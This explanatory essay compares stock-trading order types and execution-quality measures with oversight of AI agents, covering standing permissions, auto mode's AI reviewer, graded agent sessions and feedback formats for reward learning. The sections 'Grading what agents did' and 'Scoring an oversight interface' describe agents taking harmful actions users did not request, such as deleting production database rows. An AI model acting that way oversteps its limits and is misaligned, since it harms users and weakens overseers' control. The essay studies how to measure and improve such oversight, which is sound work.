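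Linnainmaa considered whether investors choose limit orders because they hate selling at a loss, and concluded that this did not appear to explain the findings. If it did, the orders would be a symptom of the disposition effect instead of a cause of its appearance.

### What the choice of order reveals

In *Retail Investors' Disposition Effect and Order Choices*, De Winne, Palan and Luong (2026) accept that limit orders can bias measures of the disposition effect but argue that these measures still reveal something about the investor. Their evidence comes from a laboratory experiment and from customer accounts at a Belgian online broker between 2003 and 2021.

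An earlier version, De Winne, Luong and Palan (2022), describes the experiment in detail. Students traded five simulated shares in two 15-minute rounds, and their pay depended on their performance in one of them. In one round, they could use both market and limit orders. In the other, they could use only market orders, so no sale could come from an earlier limit order. The researchers divided each person's proportion of gains realized by their proportion of losses realized. A ratio above 1 means the person sold gains more readily than losses.

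The disposition effect appeared even without limit orders, so limit orders cannot fully explain it, at least among these students. The researchers divided participants into three equal groups by how likely they were to sell an available gain relative to an available loss in the market-order round. The median ratio in the middle group was 3.07, which means a typical person in that group was about three times as likely to sell an available gain as an available loss.

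Limit orders inflated the measure, as Linnainmaa had argued. Among people with the same ratio in the market-order round, those who sold only through limit orders had a ratio about 5.9 points higher in the round that allowed them than those who never sold through them. But people's rankings were fairly stable, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the rounds. Of the people in the lowest third when limit orders were available, 66% were also in the lowest third without them, and 6% were in the highest. Of those in the highest third, 62% were also in the highest third without them, and 4% were in the lowest. Chance would put about 33% in each third.

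This check leaves out some of the people who matter most to Linnainmaa's argument. The ratio divides by the proportion of losses realized, so it is undefined for anyone who never sells at a loss, such as the investor with ten limit orders at $105. In the experiment, the researchers could calculate the ratio in both rounds for only 151 of 213 participants. Everyone also played the round with limit orders first, so practice may explain some of the differences between rounds.

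The experiment is therefore better evidence that the measure can tell strong tendencies from weak ones than of how much of the disposition effect in real markets comes from limit orders. Limit orders could produce a large part of the pattern, as Linnainmaa argues, and people who dislike selling at a loss could also use those orders differently.

De Winne and colleagues found that people with a strong disposition effect submit relatively more of their sell orders for shares that have gained value than other investors do. When they try to sell a losing share, they are more likely to set a limit at or above what they paid, to set it further above the market price, and to leave the order open until they cancel it. In the experiment, the odds of setting a limit at or above the purchase price of a losing share were six times as high for the third of participants with the strongest disposition effect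 as for the third with the weakest. If the weakest third did this 40% of the time, for example, the strongest third would do it 80% of the time.

Trade records often omit the decisions investors express through limit orders because the orders never execute. *Retail Limit Orders* (Anand, Samadi and colleagues, 2026) reports that limit orders account for nearly 30% of the shares in US retail investors' orders but only a little over 18% of the shares they trade.

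Even the price on an order has to be read alongside the market price when the order was placed. Suppose two investors each bought a share for $100 and have an open order to sell it at $105, and the share now trades at $80. The first placed the order immediately after buying, when $105 was 5% above the market price. The second placed it today, when $105 is about 31% above it. Today's order suggests that the second investor is unwilling to accept a loss, or at least expects a large recovery. The first investor may just have forgotten the older order.

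Order prices can reveal other reference points too. *Investor Behavior at the 52-Week High* (Della Vedova, Grant and Westerholm) found that household investors sell much more, particularly through limit orders, when a share is at its highest price of the past year. The researchers interpret this as anchoring on that price, much as people pricing a bet seem to start from the prize.

### When the form changes what people do

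The order type can change an investor's behavior as well as how a researcher interprets it. Fischbacher, Hoffmann and Schudy (2017) ran an experiment in which some investors could set prices at which their shares would sell automatically. These investors sold significantly more of their losing shares. Others had to state price limits but received only a reminder when a share reached one. The reminder did not reduce the disposition effect.

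Both groups could plan to sell at a loss, but the plan was more likely to lead to a sale when the order executed automatically. It is less clear which decision better represents what they wanted. Someone who ignores the reminder may be avoiding an unpleasant but sensible sale, or may have learned something new about the company.

Similarly, when people in Yan's experiment approved actions they had earlier marked "never", the approval prompt recorded their later judgment. A standing rule would have enforced their earlier one and blocked the actions.

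Automatic orders also make it easy to mistake the effect of a rule for a change in psychology. *How do limit orders affect the disposition effect on highly liquid markets* (2021) reports that inexperienced traders who used automatic orders avoided or reversed the disposition effect, and may have reduced their losses. Those orders included stop-loss orders, which sell falling shares and, as the ten-share example shows, can produce a complete reversal for someone who has no opinion. The traders may have become more willing to accept losses, but the reversal alone doesn't establish this.

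### Reading an overseer's answer

In AI oversight, by analogy, developers should interpret an answer using both the option the overseer picked and the rule that produced the record. The closest parallel to a limit order is a standing permission, which also acts later without a new decision. Suppose two overseers would refuse the same 3 commands out of 100. The first sees all 100 prompts and approves 97% of them. The second has chosen "don't ask again" for 80 harmless commands, so sees only 20 prompts and approves 17, or 85%. The second overseer looks much stricter, although the two agree about every command. A developer who kept the permission rules and the full list of commands could discover that agreement by checking which commands each rule let through.

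Researchers who train AI systems from feedback have a formal way to take the available options into account. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every piece of feedback as a choice from a set:

P(c) = exp(β × r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β × r(ψ(c′)))

Here c is the person's answer, ψ(c) is the behavior the answer stands for, r is how good the person considers that behavior, and β again measures how consistently people choose what they prefer. The sum in the denominator covers every permitted answer c′. With two answers and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

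*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) applies the same framework to a robot's off switch. Pressing the switch stands for the robot halting, and leaving it alone stands for the robot carrying on. If a person gives carrying on a value of 0 and halting a value of 1, then with β = 1 they press the switch 73% of the time. If they can also correct the robot's path, and give that a value of 3, they press the switch only about 11% of the time, even though they value halting the same as before. Pressing the switch suggests that halting is better than carrying on when those are the only options, but when a correction is also available, it suggests that a correction would not have been much better than halting.

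In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), the framework treats every possible rating of a behavior as standing for that same behavior, so the formula alone gives a 2 and a 7 equal probability. To use ratings, researchers have to add an assumption about what the numbers mean, which brings back the problem of overseers' private standards.

When people can choose between types of feedback, that choice is informative too. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* calls it a *meta-choice* and illustrates it with a robot crossing a grid that contains lava, where a person can switch the robot off or correct its path. A learning method that also treated the choice of feedback type as evidence ruled out more wrong guesses about the person's goals than one that used only the feedback itself. The advantage disappeared when the choice between types was random. This resembles the finding that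 investors' order choices contain information about their attitude to losses.

The analogy fails for most annotators because they seldom choose their format. The developer decides whether they will rate answers or compare them, so the format isn't evidence of what an annotator wanted to express. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes methods in which the training system selects the type of feedback expected to be most informative, which might be a demonstration from a highly reliable person and a comparison from a less reliable one. Developers can still learn from the choices annotators do make, such as calling a tie or skipping an optional comment.

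Users of coding agents are more like traders, because they can choose between approving each action, reviewing a plan and letting an AI reviewer decide. But people often keep the default. Brokers typically enter a market order unless the client specifies something else, according to *Understanding Order Types Can Save Time and Money* (2016), a guide from FINRA, which oversees US brokers. Many European brokers make limit orders the default, according to the 2022 paper by De Winne and colleagues. A European investor's limit order may therefore reflect the broker's default more than the investor's preference. Similarly, as Claude Code's auto mode becomes the default, someone who uses it may never have decided to trust the AI reviewer.

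Another difference is that limit orders follow an exact rule, so researchers can use past prices to simulate the trades of an investor with no opinion and measure how much of a pattern the orders alone produce. Developers can do the same with standing permissions. But there is no rule to simulate for how an overseer's priorities might shift with the format, such as caring more about accuracy when choosing between two answers than when rating them, so developers have to ask people in both formats.

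## Execution quality: measuring whether an instruction got what was meant

*Execution quality* is how well a client's trade compares with a benchmark based on market prices, which indicate what the same order could have obtained. This comparison can show how an order type affects the client as well as the record. Economists and regulators have measured execution quality for decades, and their methods are a useful model for checking whether an overseer's answer produced what the overseer wanted. However, AI oversight lacks the kind of benchmark these methods rely on.

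### One trade, four measures

Suppose a client wants to buy 100 shares. The highest price any buyer is offering (the best bid) is $99.95, and the lowest price any seller will accept (the best offer) is $100.05. The midpoint between them, $100, is the benchmark, and the 10-cent gap is the quoted spread. The client places a market order and pays $100.03 a share.

The *effective spread* compares the price with the midpoint:

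Effective spread = 2 × D × (P − M) / M

P is the price of the trade, M is the midpoint when the order arrived, and D is 1 for a purchase and −1 for a sale. Doubling the difference approximates the cost of buying and later selling. The result here is 0.06%. Some researchers leave out the 2, which would give 0.03%, or 3 *basis points* (hundredths of a percent).

*Price improvement* is how much better the price was than the best quote. The client paid 2 cents less than the best offer, an improvement of 20% of the quoted spread. The *fill rate* is the number of shares traded divided by the number ordered, which was 100% here.

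Now suppose the client places a limit order at $99.90 instead. Sixty shares trade at that price. Then the price rises, and the client gives up and buys the other 40 at $100.40. The 60 shares alone make the limit order look like a bargain. *Implementation shortfall* also counts the shares that the order failed to buy:

Implementation shortfall = f × D × (P − M) / M + (1 − f) × D × (P′ − M) / M

Here f is the fill rate and P′ is the price of the remaining shares. The result is 0.6 × (−0.10%) + 0.4 × 0.40%, or 10 basis points, compared with 3 for the market order. The limit order cost more overall even though every share it bought was cheaper.

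This calculation assumes that the client still wanted all 100 shares. A client who wanted them only at $99.90 or less lost nothing when 40 failed to trade, because the order worked as intended. The record is the same for both clients, so even the most complete of these measures depends on an assumption about intent.

### Does the order type change the cost?

Peterson and Sirri (2002), in *Order Submission Strategy and the Curious Case of Marketable Limit Orders*, compared market orders with marketable limit orders, using almost 1.5 million orders sent to the New York Stock Exchange over two weeks in 1997. The average effective spread was 0.240% for market orders and 0.260% for marketable limit orders, even though both execute at once and so should cost about the same.

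Splitting the orders by size changes the picture:

| Order size | Share that were marketable limit orders | Cost of market orders | Cost of marketable limit orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100–500 shares | 23% | 0.199% | 0.205% |
| 501–5,000 shares | 54% | 0.321% | 0.269% |
| Over 5,000 shares | 73% | 0.490% | 0.457% |
| All orders | 38% | 0.240% | 0.260% |

Marketable limit orders cost less than market orders for medium and large trades and only slightly more for small ones. Their overall average cost was higher because traders used them more for large trades, which cost more with either order type. With the same mix of sizes as the market orders, they would have cost about 0.229% on average, less than the market orders did.

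Traders also chose between the types according to market conditions. Peterson and Sirri corrected for this by estimating what each order would have cost as the other type. They found that the average trader had picked the cheaper one. Individual investors chose less well than institutions and other professionals. They estimated that switching would have saved at least 0.1% on a quarter of individuals' orders but on only 2% of the others. Peterson and Sirri caution that their estimates may have left out something that mattered to individuals, such as a difference in commissions.

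Ordinary limit orders raise a further problem because they wait for a better price, and some may never trade. Anand and colleagues studied more than 27 million orders that clients of 19 US retail brokers placed in May 2020. Ordinary limit orders made up 25.5% of them, and the rest were market orders and marketable limit orders, which the researchers grouped as "marketable orders".

Limit orders that executed got prices averaging 20 basis points better than the midpoint. But only about 65% of limit orders executed, nearly always in full. For the rest, the researchers assumed that the client traded at the quote available when the order ended, which is the harshest of the usual assumptions. This reduced the average advantage across all limit orders to 8 basis points, so an unfilled order must have cost roughly 14. Marketable orders cost 1.1 basis points, so limit orders were still about 9 basis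 points cheaper.

The difference remained when the researchers compared only orders to buy or sell the same stock within the same five minutes. They also considered whether skilled traders were using limit orders when marketable orders would do badly. If so, marketable orders should have cost more in five-minute periods that also contained limit orders, but they cost about the same. Patience probably explains part of the result, since Anand and colleagues report that more than 60% of the limit orders stayed open for at least ten minutes, giving the price time to reach them. The advantage was larger when prices were more volatile, so it may be smaller in calmer months than May 2020.

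This finding is consistent with Linnainmaa's finding that limit orders make investors' results look worse, because the two studies measure different things. In the earlier example, the order to buy at $95 executed only after bad news and lost the investor $15 a share. Implementation shortfall would compare the $95 with the $100 market price when the order arrived and record a 5% saving. It measures whether the client got a good price relative to the market at that time, not whether the client was glad to have the shares afterwards.

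### The same order at six accounts

An order type also leaves some decisions to the broker. With a market order, the investor requests the best available price, and the broker chooses where to look for it. Schwarz, Barber and colleagues (2025), in *The "Actual Retail Price" of Equity Trades*, tested how much this choice matters by placing about 85,000 simultaneous market orders through six accounts at five brokers.

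Schwarz and colleagues chose 128 stocks that varied in price, company size, volatility and liquidity, and added a few popular ones. They traded from December 2021 to June 2022, spending about $100 on most orders. Each time, they bought the same stock through several accounts at nearly the same moment, in random order, and sold it about half an hour later. They compared the results with trades at the midpoint to remove the effect of general price movements.

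| Account | Price improvement, as a share of the quoted spread | Cost of buying and selling, without commission |
|---|---|---|
| TD Ameritrade | 47.2% | 0.072% |
| E*Trade | 36.1% | 0.197% |
| Fidelity | 35.8% | 0.234% |
| Robinhood | 26.8% | 0.314% |
| Interactive Brokers Lite | 19.5% | 0.444% |
| Interactive Brokers Pro | 18.8% | 0.462% |

For $1,000 of shares, the cost ranged from 72 cents to $4.62. The pattern was similar for orders of $1,000 and $5,000.

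Brokers send most retail orders to *wholesalers*, firms that trade with the client directly instead of passing the order to an exchange. TD Ameritrade's price improvement exceeded Robinhood's by 22.5 percentage points even when both brokers used the same wholesaler, so that gap can't come from one broker choosing worse wholesalers in return for payments. The payments were also only a fraction of a cent per share, too small to explain the differences between brokers.

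The researchers suspect that wholesalers give better prices to brokers whose customers are more profitable to trade with. Price improvement varied by 31 to 36 points with the balance of buying and selling in the minute around a trade, so wholesalers seem to respond to the orders they receive. This evidence is only suggestive, because the researchers could not see each broker's other customers. If they are right, the price a client gets depends partly on who else uses the same broker.

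Brokers don't always correct such differences. *Who Is Minding the Store?* (Huang, Jorion and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up study of 150,000 trades, found that some wholesalers were persistently more expensive than others for the same broker, yet most brokers hardly changed where they sent orders. In a simulation, choosing wholesalers by past performance cut trading costs by 34%.

A client with one account would see none of this, since each order executed promptly and at a legal price. The public reports on execution quality did not help much, because they left out orders for fewer than 100 shares and did not separate a wholesaler's results by broker. The SEC has since extended the reports to brokers with many customers and to some stop orders, with a compliance date of August 1, 2026.

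### The stop orders of August 24, 2015

Sometimes a broker follows an instruction perfectly and the client still gets something they never wanted. This happened to some investors with stop orders on August 24, 2015, when US share prices fell sharply at the start of trading and then mostly recovered.

Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility* reprints the summary of the SEC's research note on that morning. The largest fund tracking the S&P 500 opened 5.2% below Friday's closing price, was down 7.8% by 9:35, and was back above its opening price by 9:40. Between 9:30 and 9:45, more than a fifth of the companies in the S&P 500 traded at least 10% below Friday's close. Six of the 41 largest US companies fell more than 20%.

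Buyers had become scarce just as selling increased sharply. For the largest companies, the number of shares on offer near the current price was more than 70% below normal in the opening minutes, while trading volume was more than 400% above normal. The SEC concluded that much of the selling came from orders that were relatively insensitive to Friday's prices.

A stop order can add to this kind of selling, because once triggered it sells for whatever buyers will pay. InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* describes a financial adviser who had set stop orders 15% below the market. By the time they executed, the loss was 30%.

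Whether such a sale counts as good execution depends on the benchmark. Suppose a share closes at $100 on Friday and the client has a stop order at $85. On Monday, the price plunges, the order executes at $70, and the share ends the day at $95.

| Benchmark | Shortfall per share | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Best bid at the moment of sale, $70 | $0 | How well the broker carried out the order |
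| Stop price, $85 | $15 | How far the sale fell below the price the client had named |
| Closing price, $95 | $25 | What the client lost by selling during a brief fall |

By the usual measure, the broker did nothing wrong. But the client may have meant, "Sell if the company has lost a lasting part of its value, but not because buyers have disappeared for ten minutes." A stop order reduces this to one number, the price that triggers the sale. SEC staff said at the agency's *Equity Market Structure Advisory Committee Meeting* (2016) that a stop order triggered by a brief fall may not reflect an investor's wish to respond to "fundamental moves".

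A client can add a limit price, so that the order triggers at $85 but won't sell below $80. In the example, this would have prevented the sale at $70, and the client could have sold at $95 later that day. But if the price had kept falling to $50, the client would still have owned the share. SEC staff called this a trade-off between protection from unexpected prices and certainty of execution. The order still doesn't express what the client meant, because a limit price doesn't let them specify how long a fall has to last.

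According to FindKnowDo's *SEC Investor Education Office Offers Advice on "Stop" and "Stop-Limit" Orders*, some brokers trigger a stop order when the last sale reaches the stop price, while others use current quotes. The same order could therefore execute at one broker and not at another.

Nobody has established how much stop orders contributed to the fall. At the 2016 meeting, the SEC's staff reported that market orders made up more than 90% of the large order imbalances on one exchange, NYSE Arca, when trading in falling securities paused and restarted. Some of those orders must have begun as stop orders, but investors also place market orders directly. Markets Media's *Industry Seeks to Short Stop Orders* reports that speakers at the meeting blamed market orders for much of the imbalance. CFA Institute's *Did Investor Stop Orders or Liquidity Disincentives Cause Aug ’15 Flash Crash?* (2016)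 treats the role of stop orders as an open question. Part of the fall was not accidental, because the broad market had dropped about 5% before regular trading began.

The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop orders and advised investors to put a limit price on their orders. The problem remained because brokers already held the vast majority of stop orders on their own systems. A representative of the broker Charles Schwab defended stop orders at the meeting as useful for people who can't watch the market all day, but said that clients often forget about them. A client may discover that an order has sold shares they had since decided to keep.

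### Grading what agents did

AI agents also do things that their users permitted but did not want. Anthropic tried to measure this in real use when it compared manual approval with auto mode's AI reviewer. It took Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and had an AI model grade them on two scales from 0 to 10.

One scale measured the severity of harm. A 0 was a fully reversible action confined to the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file. A 7 was damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database, and a 10 was irreversible harm to a whole company. The other scale measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Together, the scales distinguished deleting a database on the user's orders from deleting it while fixing something else.

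Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of severity 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Anthropic found a higher rate with manual approval at every severity level it tested.

These are percentages of flagged sessions, so they do not show how often either mode causes serious harm. If the safety system flagged auto-mode sessions more than about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, auto mode would have the higher rate of detected harm per session. Anthropic doesn't report the flag rate for either mode. The sample also includes only accounts that agreed to let the company use their data, and it misses any harm the safety system failed to flag.

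Users also chose their own mode, which creates the problem that Peterson and Sirri found with large orders. Careful users may approve actions by hand because they are working on live systems, where a severity of 7 is possible, while someone experimenting with a personal project has no production database to delete. Comparing sessions with similar tasks and access would reduce this problem, but Anthropic reports no such comparison. Anand and colleagues took a similar approach when they compared orders in the same stock within the same five minutes.

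Part of the gap may also come from standing permissions rather than the prompts. As of June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Auto mode sets aside the broadest of these rules. If manual sessions included actions that a rule had let through, nobody reviewed those actions, so they are weak evidence of how well people answer prompts.

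Anthropic had an interest in the result, since it published the comparison to justify making auto mode the default. It also built the agent, the AI reviewer and the safety system that selected the sessions. The article doesn't report the number of sessions or whether people checked the model's grades. The result agrees with the experiment in which paid testers missed most of the dangerous commands. So auto mode may well be safer for typical users, but the regrading can't establish by how much.

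The method is still more informative than an approval rate because it compares what happened with what the user asked for. Its weakness is that it relies on what the user "explicitly" requested, which may not be what they meant. The investor with the stop order did ask to sell at whatever price was available, and a user can ask for a command without understanding what it will delete. Graders would attribute the resulting harm to the request. They could also count an action against the agent when the user hadn't mentioned it but would have welcomed it, though only if they considered the action harmful.

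### Scoring an oversight interface

Anthropic's two scales measure harm but not the useful work an interface prevents. An agent that never did anything would score perfectly on both, just as a limit order that never executes never trades at a bad price. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions since mid-May had included a blocked action. Some of those blocks presumably prevented harm, and others may have stopped work the user wanted.

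Implementation shortfall suggests a score that includes both kinds of loss:

Loss = harm from unwanted actions + value of wanted work left undone + cost of the overseer's time

Suppose researchers test two interfaces on 100 server cleanups each. All the overseers want the agent to delete only log files older than 30 days. The penalty for an unfinished cleanup is 10 points. Both interfaces take the same amount of the overseers' time, so time doesn't affect the comparison.

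| | Interface A | Interface B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs finished | 95 | 70 |
| Jobs in which the agent deleted recent logs | 10 | 1 |
| Total loss if losing recent logs costs 50 points | 550 | 350 |
| Total loss if losing recent logs costs 10 points | 150 | 310 |

Interface B is better than Interface A if the penalty for losing recent logs is more than about 28 points. A developer would always favor B if they reported only harm, and A if they reported only finished jobs.

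To run such a test, researchers could ask overseers to write down what they want, including anything the agent must not do, before they see the interface. They would then assign overseers to an interface at random, which prevents the selection that complicates both the trading studies and Anthropic's. The agent would work on copies of real systems, where mistakes do no damage. Graders who do not know which interface produced a result would compare it with what the overseer wrote beforehand. They should grade every session, or a random sample, instead of only the flagged ones.

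The broker experiment suggests repeating the test with several agents. An approved command usually does the same thing whichever agent proposed it, but two agents can carry out the same plan or written instruction differently. If an interface does well with only one agent, that agent may be making up for what the interface leaves out.

The analogy with trading fails because oversight has no benchmark like the midpoint. The midpoint exists before the client's order arrives, comes from other people's offers, and is the same for everyone. It also allows both a bad price and a missed trade to be measured in dollars. There is no market price for what an overseer meant, so someone has to decide whether to deduct 10 points or 50 for losing the logs. Even in trading, dollars measure only part of what clients care about. Economists at the SEC compared cost, speed and fill rates separately in 2004,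 noting that their importance varies among participants.

The overseer can supply a benchmark, but every version has faults. Instructions written beforehand leave out whatever the overseer did not think of, such as the database. A judgment made afterwards can include the database, but it may depend on luck. An overseer may forgive a reckless deletion because nobody happened to need the files, just as the investor in the stop-order example might have been grateful for the sale at $70 if the share had gone on to fall to $50. The format in which researchers ask for that judgment can also shift it, as it can any other judgment.

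Using both benchmarks would at least show which results are uncertain. If one interface produces a smaller loss when measured against both the earlier instructions and the later judgments, the result holds whichever benchmark better represents intent. Where the benchmarks give different results, the individual cases need to be examined. For example, graders working only from the assigned tasks would count the unrequested call to the airport in Yan's experiment as an unwanted action, while many of the travelers might count it as help.

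## Formats that let overseers say more, and what they cost

The overseer with the nearly full disk could attach a condition to the command, rewrite it, or say how much losing the recent logs would matter. These answers convey more than a yes or no, but they take longer and give the overseer more ways to make a mistake. Researchers have tested several such formats on AI systems, mostly since 2025. The extra information often helps, though less than it would if people reported it perfectly and AI systems always acted on it correctly.

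### Asking what an improvement is worth

Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers to compare pairs of AI answers and say how much they would pay to get the better answer instead of the worse one, which economists call their *willingness to pay*. Money is useful here because its units have a definite size. An improvement worth $5 should count as much as five improvements worth $1, whereas a rating of 5 need not mean five times as much as a rating of 1.

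The labelers gave amounts for more than 25,000 pairs and estimated that this took them only 6–10% longer than choosing alone. Training then tries to make the gap between two answers' scores match the stated amount, w, by minimizing this error:

Error = (r(better) − r(worse) − w)²

If w is 5, a gap of 3 is too small and a gap of 7 is too large. Ordinary training on choices would keep widening the gap in both cases.

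To check that the amounts were more than noise, Whitfill and Slocum trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, then used both to predict the amounts for new pairs. The first model's squared error was 56% lower, so the labelers' amounts must follow some pattern that a model can learn. But the test favors the first model, because only that model was trained to predict amounts. Unless the researchers first rescaled the second model's scores, some of its error comes from a difference in units.

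The experiment with three prompts was a more useful test because it also asked labelers which model they preferred overall. Training favored the labeler's preferred model in 83% of 401 cases with choices alone and 90% with amounts. In the 48 cases where the two methods favored different models, amounts led to an acceptable result 92% of the time and choices 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because some labelers liked both models equally.) However, the same labelers gave both the amounts and the overall verdicts, and some may have reached their verdict by adding up their amounts.

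The gains were smaller when Whitfill and Slocum used the amounts to train a chatbot:

| Test | Trained on choices | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the answer people preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, with each pair weighted by the stated amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only for pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only for pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
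| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts hardly changed how often the chatbot favored the preferred answer, which stayed close to chance. The chatbot did somewhat better on the pairs that mattered most to the labelers and clearly worse on style, which is the trade-off the method is meant to make. However, Whitfill and Slocum give no margins of error for these figures. On Arena-Hard, the chatbot won 55% more comparisons but still lost most of them.

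The gain was much larger in a simulation where a reward model supplied exact preference strengths. Training on these for 2,000 steps worked better than training on choices for 14,000. The amounts people give are not exact, and nobody in this study had to pay what they said, so a labeler could say $20 for a better answer without ever being willing to spend it. Pricing also has its own biases. Just as students overpriced long shots, labelers might overprice an answer that could save them money.

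Whitfill and Slocum divide each labeler's amounts by how much those amounts usually vary. This stops someone who thinks in hundreds of dollars from outweighing someone who thinks in cents, but it also removes real differences in how much people care. In the earlier example with 200 enthusiasts for answer A and 800 mild opponents, A had the highest average utility because the enthusiasts cared ten times as much. Rescaling would make everyone's preference the same size, and A would lose by four to one.

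### Inferring strength from behavior

People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference, so a developer could try to infer the strength of a preference from response time. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) does this without assuming that a given response time indicates the same strength for everyone. It uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those made by one labeler.

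Suppose that one labeler makes three choices in 1.2, 1.7 and 2.3 seconds. The method ranks them in that order, from strongest to weakest, and puts a fixed value of zero at the bottom. It then treats the ranking as a series of picks:

P(i comes next) = exp(s_i) / Σ exp(s_j)

Here s_i is the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's score in comparison i, and the sum covers everything not yet ranked, including the zero. If the three gaps are 1.7, 1.0 and 0.5, the chance of this exact ranking is 0.505 × 0.506 × 0.622, or about 16%. If all the gaps were zero, the chance would be 1 in 24, or about 4%. Training adjusts the scores to make the observed rankings more likely. Because the zero is included, training also favors a higher score for the chosen answer in each pair. With only one comparison in a group, the method is the same as the Bradley–Terry model.

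The method works only if faster answers mean stronger preferences within each group. When Kaufmann and colleagues simulated people for whom this was true, their method matched ordinary training with 61–83% of the data. Response times were not useful on MultiPref, a dataset of real judgments by 227 crowdworkers, possibly because the workers also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge several qualities and explain their choice, so the recorded time included much more than choosing.

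The researchers tried two other measures of preference strength on the same dataset. Using the workers' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference improved accuracy on a standard test of reward models by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Using agreement among the four people who judged each pair improved accuracy by 3 points, and matched the accuracy of ordinary training with about 30% fewer pairs. A developer who normally collects one judgment per pair would have to pay for several to use this signal.

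Agreement also has the same weakness as vote counts, because people can agree just as often about a spelling mistake as about dangerous medical advice. Response times could be even more misleading for approval prompts, because an overseer who has stopped reading will probably press "Yes" quickly, and the method would treat that as a strong preference. Grouping answers by person would not help, since the same person may read some prompts and skip others.

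### Choosing on several criteria

A robot can plate toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic, or use a spatula and drop the toast. Someone who has to say which attempt was better overall must decide how to weigh cleanliness against success. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) instead let people name criteria, such as speed or hygiene, and pick the better attempt on each or call the two equal.

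One reward model learns from all these choices. It takes a video and the name of a criterion, and scores the video on that criterion. Because it builds on a model already trained on language, it can learn that "fast" and "speed" mean much the same thing. The robot then trains on its past attempts and their scores, so it learns what a fast or clean attempt looks like. An operator can then ask the robot for a high score on whichever criteria matter.

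The table compares this with asking for one overall choice. Both methods used about the same number of answers, except for folding shorts. Collecting that many overall choices for the shorts would have cost too much, so the overall-choice method had only a little over half as many:

| Task | Who chose the criteria | Success with one overall choice | Success with several criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
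| Setting a table | Researchers | 77% | 94% |
| Folding shorts | Researchers | 30% | 55% |
| Putting a cube in a chosen bowl | Researchers | 19% | 81% |
| Plating toast | The people judging | 10% | 70% |
| Average | | 34% | 75% |

The next best method of any kind, which imitated demonstrations and successful attempts, averaged 37%. These improvements are large, but each figure comes from only 20 attempts per task, and the extra answers may explain part of the gap for folding shorts. The cube task also suits the method unusually well, because the target bowl changes and a single overall score cannot show which bowl the operator wants each time.

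The results support using separate criteria more strongly than they support letting people name them. People chose their own criteria only in the toast task, and Torne and colleagues did not test preset criteria on that task. People seem to use the freedom to name criteria, since they gave 41 different labels while judging 295 pairs of attempts. The paper also describes people shifting from judging whether the robot folded the shorts at all to judging whether it left wrinkles, but its appendix lists folding shorts among the tasks with preset criteria.

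Asking about several criteria made each answer faster to collect, because people could answer several questions after watching a pair of videos once. An overall choice took about 1.85 times as long to collect as an answer about one criterion. With about five criteria, though, each pair would still take roughly 2.7 times as long as with one overall choice. The extra time is worthwhile if watching the videos takes most of the effort, but less so if the developer could use it to judge a wider variety of attempts.

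Judging criteria separately also postpones the trade-off between them. If speed and hygiene conflict, the operator still has to decide what score to request for each, and choosing these scores automatically remains an unsolved part of the method. But the operator can change the balance without collecting new judgments, which is impossible if people have already combined the criteria in their heads.

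A *checklist* is a simpler version of the same idea: the overseer answers yes or no to a fixed list of questions about a single item. For the log files, the questions might be whether every file is older than 30 days and whether the command leaves the database alone. A system can then add up the answers, giving some questions more weight, or proceed only if every answer is yes. The overseer can express both conditions only if the designer included questions about them.

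Lian and colleagues cite VisionReward, an earlier project on generated images and videos, in which people agreed on about 89% of checklist answers. That is less impressive if most answers are the same, because two people who each say yes at random 90% of the time would agree on 82%. Lian and colleagues object that weighted checklists allow only a limited set of scores, so excellent videos can tie, as they do with pass/fail verdicts.

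### Correcting the answer or explaining what is wrong

An overseer who knows what should change can edit the output. Changing "delete all logs" to "delete logs older than 30 days" gives the agent an instruction it can follow directly. A developer can also use the edit for training by treating the new version as preferred to the old one. But the edit does not include the overseer's reason for making it, so the agent may not apply the same limit to tomorrow's cleanup or to a second command later in the plan.

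A written comment can give that reason, and the overseer doesn't need to know how to make the change. But someone else has to interpret the comment. In interviews for *Waypoint*, an experimental tool for reviewing coding plans, one programmer described giving the agent a single chance to revise a plan before editing it by hand. Changes that affected many parts of a plan were especially likely to go wrong.

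In *Waypoint*, Felder, Cena and Chen (2026) let 16 programmers comment on an agent's plan or edit it directly. They left 56 comments and made only two direct edits to the plan's text, plus eight changes to its lists of tests and other checks. They evidently preferred to explain the problem and let the agent rewrite the plan. They had never worked on this program before, which probably made editing harder, so programmers might edit more in projects they know well.

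### Reviewing a plan before the agent starts

Reviewing a plan lets the overseer comment on steps the agent has not yet taken. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) revise plans with their agents to avoid expected problems. By contrast, 30.8% of the respondents surveyed by Salerno and colleagues review changes step by step. One person in that study said following an agent's reasoning too closely made them "more of a maintainer of AI" than a user benefiting from it.

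People who are given a plan to review may not review it carefully. Of the ten people who work with software agents in Felder and colleagues' interviews, six said that they skim plans, limit the time they spend on them or skip past them, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. Some saw little risk because they could undo the changes or inspect the code later. Anthropic's 39% plan-rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of how carefully people read the plans they accept.

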